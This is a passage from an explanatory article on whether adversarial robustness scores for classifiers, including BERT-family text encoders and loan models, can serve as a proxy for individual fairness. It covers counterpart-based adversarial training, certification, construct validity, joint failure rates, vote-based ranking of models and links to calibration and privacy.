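Rivas and Frank did not train a model with the budget but without adversarial training, so their results don't show whether adversarial training makes parity easier or harder to achieve. They also mention an earlier study on the Adult dataset by Sooksatra and Rivas, in which adversarial training increased a different measure of group unfairness.

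None of the models in this experiment takes sex as an input, so they all have a fairness attack rate of zero for sex under identical edits, whether their parity gap is 24 points or 0.25.

### Putting the counterpart into training

For individual fairness, the most direct approach is to change S. Ehyaei and colleagues do this by adding a person's twins, the causal version of counterparts. They construct the set in three steps:

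1. Use a causal model to separate each feature into a part that its causes explain and a remainder that belongs to the individual.
2. Change the sensitive attribute freely, at no cost in distance, and change the remainders slightly.
3. Recompute all the features from the new values.

Suppose that, in the causal model, being a woman reduces someone's working week by four hours. The counterpart of a woman who works 36 hours is then a man who works 40. If the set allows an error of one hour, it contains women who work 35 to 37 hours and men who work 39 to 41. Adversarial training searches for the record in this set with the highest loss and reduces the loss on it. A model that gives the correct answer for the whole set is both robust and fair, as in the earlier case where the counterpart lies inside the perturbation set.

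Ehyaei and colleagues turn this into a training method called CAPIFY, whose loss includes a term based on the set. They report that it produced accurate, fair and robust classifiers on real and synthetic data. But the method needs a causal model, and an incorrect model would train the classifier to treat the wrong people alike. Training with the true label also assumes that the woman who works 36 hours and the man who works 40 would both repay.

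Li and colleagues tried a simpler approach that needs no causal model. They ran black-box RIFair on 1,000 training texts from Bias in Bios, added the resulting failures to the training data, and retrained the four language encoders. They then attacked the retrained models with RIFair on test texts:

| Model | Right but different | Wrong but same | Wrong and different |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 24.9% → 13.8% | 43.7% → 31.7% | 34.5% → 14.9% |
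| RoBERTa | 26.1% → 12.7% | 42.3% → 28.8% | 29.5% → 15.2% |
| DistilBERT | 27.2% → 14.9% | 42.7% → 31.9% | 28.7% → 16.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 25.2% → 12.4% | 42.9% → 29.9% | 33.2% → 15.4% |
| Average | 25.9% → 13.5% | 42.9% → 30.6% | 31.5% → 15.5% |

All three kinds of failure became less common in all four models. The models did not simply learn to ignore their input, because that would have made "wrong but same" failures more common. The two kinds of unequal result fell by about half and "wrong but same" by less than a third, possibly because "wrong but same" includes texts that the models misclassify without any attack. Li and colleagues don't report accuracy on clean texts, which would help to check this explanation and show whether retraining made the models less accurate on those texts.

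The main weakness is that the test used the same attack as the training. The models may have learned to handle RIFair's particular synonyms and still fail against TextFooler or MAFT. The study also did not compare them with models retrained on the same number of additional ordinary texts.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement is in fairness. Because RIFair can word the two texts in a pair differently, retraining could remove many unequal results by making the model less sensitive to wording, without making it less sensitive to gender. Testing the retrained models with the same edits to both texts would separate the two effects.

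Retraining also changed the order of the models. DistilBERT had the fewest "wrong and different" failures before retraining and the most afterwards, while BERT went from last place to first. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.8, so the original ranking was a poor guide to which model would do best after retraining. However, the retrained models are only 1.4 points apart, so chance may explain much of the new order.

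### What the training perturbations leave out

The linear model from earlier helps to explain when robustness training should improve individual fairness. Its failure rates are 2c / L for robustness and (2c + g) / L for fairness. Adversarial training that leaves the sensitive attribute alone can reduce c, the largest shift that an attacker can cause, but it has no direct reason to reduce g, the reliance on that attribute. Suppose it halves c and leaves L, the range of scores, unchanged:

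| Model | c | g | Robustness failures | Fairness failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear A, before | 1 | 0.2 | 40% | 44% |
| Linear A, after | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20% | 24% |
| Linear B, before | 1 | 9 | 10% | 55% |
| Linear B, after | 0.5 | 9 | 5% | 50% |

The same training almost halves Linear A's fairness failures but barely helps Linear B, whose failures come from relying on the attribute. Rivas and Frank found the same pattern for group fairness, where adversarial training removed the inequality that the attack added but not the inequality that was already there.

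Adversarial training could even increase g, the model's reliance on gender. An attack that changes working hours makes that feature less reliable, so the model may give more weight to features that the attack cannot change, including gender. If Linear A's g rose from 0.2 to 1.5 while c fell to 0.5, its robustness failures would drop from 40% to 20%, but its fairness failures would rise from 44% to 50%.

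None of these studies tests that possibility directly. Rivas and Frank's attack can change age and hours but not marital status or family relationship, which partly reveal sex. In their logistic regression, adversarial training widened the gap between high-earning men's and women's chances of a correct prediction from 12.2 to 17.3 points on clean records. A shift towards the protected features would produce this effect, but the results varied by more than 4 points between runs. Ehyaei and colleagues include the sensitive attribute in the perturbation set. The attack can then change that attribute too, so relying on it no longer makes the model more robust.

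## When a robustness score can stand in for reliability

A bank buying a loan model may find a published robustness score for it but no fairness score. If the bank chooses by robustness and hopes the model also treats similar people alike, it is using robustness as a *proxy*, a measured quantity that guides a decision about an unmeasured one.

Whether a bank can reasonably use robustness scores to judge fairness depends on the decision it is making. To pick the fairest model, it only needs the two rankings to agree on the top model. To screen out unfair models, it needs those models to have poor robustness scores too. To certify that a model is fair, it needs every robust model to be fair, so a single robust but unfair model rules out this use.

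### Picking, screening and certifying

The rank correlation between robustness and fairness is a poor guide to whether the most robust model is also the fairest. BERT ranks first of the seven models on both measures under every attack, so a bank that chose by robustness would get the fairest model even under gradient RIFair, where the two rankings correlate at only 0.32. But if two rankings of seven models differed only in the order of the top two, they would correlate at 0.96, and the bank would get the second-fairest model.

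A different one of the four encoders ranks first on robustness, on fairness and on the joint score, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference. DistilBERT's fairness resistance is 0.4 or 0.6 percentage points below BERT's, depending on the attack, and its joint resistance is 3.1 points below DeBERTa-v3's. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) makes a related point about language models: pooling scores helps, but comparing models with similar scores near the top of the scale still requires tests that can distinguish them. Fairness scores between 0.971 and 0.977 are close enough to need such tests.

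Screening depends heavily on which attack produced the robustness score. Suppose the bank keeps the four most robust of the seven models:

| Attack used for the robustness screen | Fairness places of the four models kept (gradient RIFair) |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Gradient RIFair | 1, 2, 5, 7 |

The first screen works perfectly, but the second keeps Wide and Deep, which has a fairness attack rate of 0.99, and rejects the third and fourth fairest models.

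Certifying a model requires a proof rather than an attack success rate, because an attack may miss failures. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 size can change the answer of a classifier built with randomized smoothing. On ImageNet, one such classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% for perturbations with an ℓ2 size below 0.5.

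Such a certificate covers fairness only if it reaches the counterpart. If a loan record codes gender as 0 or 1, the woman and her counterpart are at distance 1, and a certificate with a radius of 0.5 does not connect them. A radius of 1.2 would, and it would leave room for other edits to the counterpart's record with a size below

√(1.2² − 1²) ≈ 0.66

If the record instead has one column for each gender, switching gender changes both columns, so the distance is √2, about 1.41. The same certificate then does not cover the counterpart.

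An average over many certificates can also hide differences between classes. When Xu and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to CIFAR-10, errors remained high for cats and dogs and low for cars and ships.

### What a proxy needs

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and they ask whether a test has *construct validity*. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this for AI benchmarks as how far a score provides evidence for claims about what it is meant to measure. It reviews 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of them offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

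*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats validity as a property of the conclusion rather than the test. A score supports a conclusion only with further assumptions, and bigger conclusions need more of them. The bank has to extend its conclusion from the test records to similar applicants, then to other attacks and kinds of edit, then to "reliability", and finally to the decision to use the model. The paper's conditions for that last step include fairness across subgroups, which an ordinary robustness score does not measure.

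There are two ways to justify robustness as a proxy for individual fairness. One is to include changes to sensitive attributes in the perturbation set. The other is to rely on an observed correlation between robustness and fairness, which requires reliable measures of both and evidence from similar models and tasks.

If the perturbation set includes changes to sensitive attributes, so that it contains every counterpart and its edited versions, a model that is robust for a person is also fair to that person. The true fairness failure rate therefore cannot exceed the true robustness failure rate. For example, a model that is not robust for 3% of people treats at most 3% of people differently from a counterpart.

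This score is no longer a proxy, because it already tests fairness. It can rule out unfairness but can't establish it, because all the failures could come from typos. If the model fails on 40% of people, the fairness failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. The score also doesn't detect models that penalise women through working hours, unless the tester uses causal "twins" instead of simple counterparts.

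**Similar models and tasks.** Research on privacy shows that a correlation can fail badly on new models. In a *model inversion attack*, someone with access to a face-recognition model tries to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, tested three defences against these attacks and found that models became easier to fool as they became more private. Accuracy with and without adversarial perturbations predicted the leakage almost perfectly (R² = 0.95).

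*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) then applied the same formula to newer defences and to ordinary training methods. The fit fell to 0.317 and the typical error rose from 5 to 34 percentage points, so a developer who had trusted the original correlation would have been badly wrong about the newer models.

Models often keep their ranking when the data changes, even when their scores change. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study that rebuilt the ImageNet test set, where models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but stayed in the same order. That study compared accuracy with accuracy, so it doesn't show that this condition is too strict. The bank wants to infer fairness from robustness, and training can change one much more than the other, as in the Linear B example.

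**Reliable measures.** Much of the drop in the privacy study came from poor measurement. Smith and colleagues made simple changes to the attack, such as using a different loss function and raising the learning rate tenfold. Against one defence, the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier recognised rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. This share also depended on the classifier. For one adversarially trained model, the standard classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while a more robust one recognised 90.1% of the same images.

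The fit recovered to 0.740 with stronger attacks and the robust classifier, although the researchers had not fitted the formula to the additional models. The correlation therefore generalised better than it first appeared, but less well than the original 0.95 suggested. Wide and Deep may be similar, because its low robustness attack rate under gradient RIFair could reflect a failed search.

Reliable measures can still agree for the wrong reason. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still cover too little of what it is supposed to measure. HELM's robustness and fairness scores, for example, could agree only because both include accuracy.

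The scores must also measure comparable quantities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Adding patients would not fix that comparison, just as adding test texts would not make a fairness attack with one attempt comparable to a joint attack with several.

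The number of models also matters. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when estimating how well benchmarks agree. With fifteen models, it puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. The usual formula, 1/√(n − 1), gives 0.41 for seven models and 0.58 for four. A standard error of 0.10 would require 101 models.

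### One score for both failures

A tester could avoid the need for a proxy by counting every input on which either property fails. This joint attack rate lies between the larger single rate and the sum of the two, provided that the joint attack succeeds exactly when one of the single attacks does. The three targeted runs of black-box RIFair show how widely the result can vary within those limits. These are averages over the four encoders:

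| Target | Robustness failures | Fairness failures | Sum | Joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right but different | 6.8% | 18.1% | 24.9% | 24.9% |
| Wrong but same | 28.7% | 6.1% | 34.8% | 30.7% |
| Wrong and different | 27.0% | 19.5% | 46.5% | 27.1% |

In the first run, almost no input had both failures, so the joint rate equals the sum of the two failure rates. In the last run, nearly every unequal pair also had a wrong prediction for the person, so the joint rate is barely above the robustness failure rate.

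When one property fails much more often than the other, it largely determines the joint rate. In the seven-model experiment, the joint ranking under gradient RIFair matches the fairness ranking. Wide and Deep comes last on both, although the attack left its prediction for the person correct in 69% of cases. Among the encoders, robustness would largely determine the joint rate if a tester combined TextFooler with MAFT, which rarely succeeds.

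The published joint score for the encoders comes from a separate attack with its own edits, so it is better treated as a third measurement than as a combination of the robustness and fairness scores. Its ranking has a correlation of −0.4 with TextFooler's robustness ranking, 0.4 with the fairness ranking under MAFT, and −0.2 with the fairness ranking under ADF.

The joint ranking also depends on the attack's target, and this kind of dependence on the attack is what made the separate rankings hard to trust. BERT has the highest joint resistance when the target is "right but different" or "wrong but same", and the lowest when the target is "wrong and different".

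Even an accurate joint rate does not show which failure occurred. The invented model B has about half the joint rate of model A but treats four times as many pairs unequally, so a bank mainly concerned with discrimination would choose the wrong model if it chose by joint rate. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a complex property separately, which here means reporting at least the two single rates.

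Reporting all four outcomes is better still, because it also shows how much the failures overlap. If an attack tries many edits on one record, the tester has to decide in advance which edited pair to count, or the same record may fall under several outcomes.

To narrow down a long list of models without combining the scores, the bank can drop any model that another one beats on both robustness and fairness. Among the seven models, only BERT remains, whichever pair of attacks supplies the scores. Among the encoders, the result depends on the measures:

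| Measures | Models not beaten on both |
|---|---|
| TextFooler and MAFT | DistilBERT, BERT |
| TextFooler and ADF | DistilBERT, BERT |
| Lowest resistance under any attack | DistilBERT, DeBERTa-v3 |

DeBERTa-v3 has the best joint score, yet the first two comparisons eliminate it because BERT beats it on both properties. With differences this small, it would be safer to treat close scores as ties and keep all four models.

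This method also needs a maximum for each failure rate. Without one, a model that fails on robustness for 1% of inputs and on fairness for 99% stays on the list as long as no other model is more robust. The bank should set both maximums first and then compare the models that meet them.

### Combining rankings by vote

If the bank still wants a single ranking, it might average the scores. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) notes that averaging assumes the metrics are of the same kind. The encoders' robustness scores span 1.7 percentage points and their fairness scores span 0.6, so a plain average gives robustness more influence on the ranking, even though nobody chose that weighting.

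Another option is to treat each metric as a voter, as Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, do. One model beats another if more metrics prefer it. With TextFooler, ADF and the joint score as the three voters, the encoders produce a cycle:

- DistilBERT beats DeBERTa-v3 on robustness and fairness.
- DeBERTa-v3 beats RoBERTa on robustness and the joint score.
- RoBERTa beats DistilBERT on fairness and the joint score.

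BERT still wins because it beats each of the others on at least two metrics, but the remaining three form a cycle, so the vote cannot rank them. Replacing ADF with MAFT removes the cycle. DeBERTa-v3 then beats DistilBERT on fairness by 0.001, and the order is BERT, DeBERTa-v3, RoBERTa, DistilBERT.

Gordienko and colleagues examined HELM's results for 23 language models on 57 exam subjects. In 51 of the subjects, they found a set of three accuracy and efficiency metrics that produced a cycle. Averaging the places instead of voting prevents cycles, but the order of two models can then depend on whether a third is included. On one subject, adding Llama 2 to a list of 15 models reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5. Such reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

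Arrow's theorem explains why no voting rule avoids all these problems. With three or more models, no rule can always produce a consistent ranking, place one model above another whenever every metric does, compare each pair without regard to other models, and keep any one metric from always determining the result. The theorem assumes that the metrics can rank the models in any pattern, but Gordienko and colleagues show that real metrics often produce more orderly rankings.

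For example, majority voting works for an odd number of metrics if the models can be placed along a line so that each metric ranks one model first and the others lower the further they are from it. In tests on many sets of models and metrics, voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. It always did so with three accuracy metrics, but in only 80.84% of cases with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. Voting is therefore most dependable when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, but the bank needs it least in those cases.

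When only the robustness and fairness rankings are combined, any two models they order differently are tied. Adding a ranking by the joint score breaks these ties, but it counts whichever property dominates that score twice. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) instead leaves some pairs unranked.

Gordienko and colleagues suggest a compromise for cases where voting produces a cycle. The tester first looks for a model that beats every other. If there is none, the tester takes the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it, and chooses among them by the application's priorities. On 80 datasets from the OpenML repository, voting gave a full ranking for 40, a clear winner for another 21, and a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19.

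*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) objects to averaging ranks because the difference in quality between adjacent ranks can vary widely. It instead measures how many standard deviations each score is from the average model's score, then takes a weighted average. This puts the metrics on a common scale, and adding new models does not change the order of the old ones if the reference averages stay fixed. The user still has to decide how much weight to give fairness relative to robustness.

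### Choosing the test items

The choice of test items can also make a score misleading. When Li and colleagues swapped "right but different" items into a test set, the same model's accuracy rose from about 84% to almost 100%, but equal treatment became less common.

Each replacement can add at most one right answer, so the researchers must have replaced at least 15.6% of the items. The share of "right but different" cases rose from 2.8% to 16.3%. Someone who saw only the accuracy would think the model had become almost perfect, but a table of all four outcomes would reveal the problem.

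Far fewer replacements can reverse a close ranking. Out of 1,000 texts, DistilBERT would withstand the attack on 717 and RoBERTa on 700. Replacing nine texts on which only DistilBERT withstands the attack with nine on which only RoBERTa does would put RoBERTa ahead, 709 to 708.

Freiesleben and Zezulka require test data to be independent of the model and to be a random sample of the cases of interest. Items chosen for their effect on a particular model violate both conditions. The bank can protect itself by drawing its own random sample of past applications and keeping it from the vendor until the test.

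### Calibration, other kinds of robustness and privacy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives each of a group of loans an 80% chance of repayment, about 80% of them are repaid. Hesse and colleagues tested 326 image models on nine qualities and found no significant rank correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error. With that many models, even a correlation of about 0.11 would be significant, so any overall relation is probably weak.

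They also found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to ordinary image corruption, such as compression, or to new kinds of image, such as sketches. One training recipe raised the share of accuracy that models kept under adversarial attack from 12% to 47%, but lowered the share they kept on corrupted images from 50% to 6%. An adversarial robustness score would be a poor guide for a buyer who needs a model to work on blurry photographs.

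Other qualities were correlated. More accurate models were usually more resistant to attack, and their accuracy and confidence varied less between classes. A proxy can therefore work for one quality and fail for another, even in the same collection of models.

A high robustness score may be a sign of weaker privacy. Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training so that a face-recognition model relied more on patterns people cannot see. The share of faces an attacker could reconstruct recognisably fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the model became easier to fool. Their explanation is that robust models rely on visible features, such as the shape of a face, which an attacker needs to produce a recognisable picture.

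*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found a similar conflict with a different attack, used to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. All six robust training methods in the study made models more vulnerable to it. A bank that screened models for robustness might therefore favour those that reveal more about past customers. However, the reconstruction results come from face-recognition models and may not carry over to loan records.
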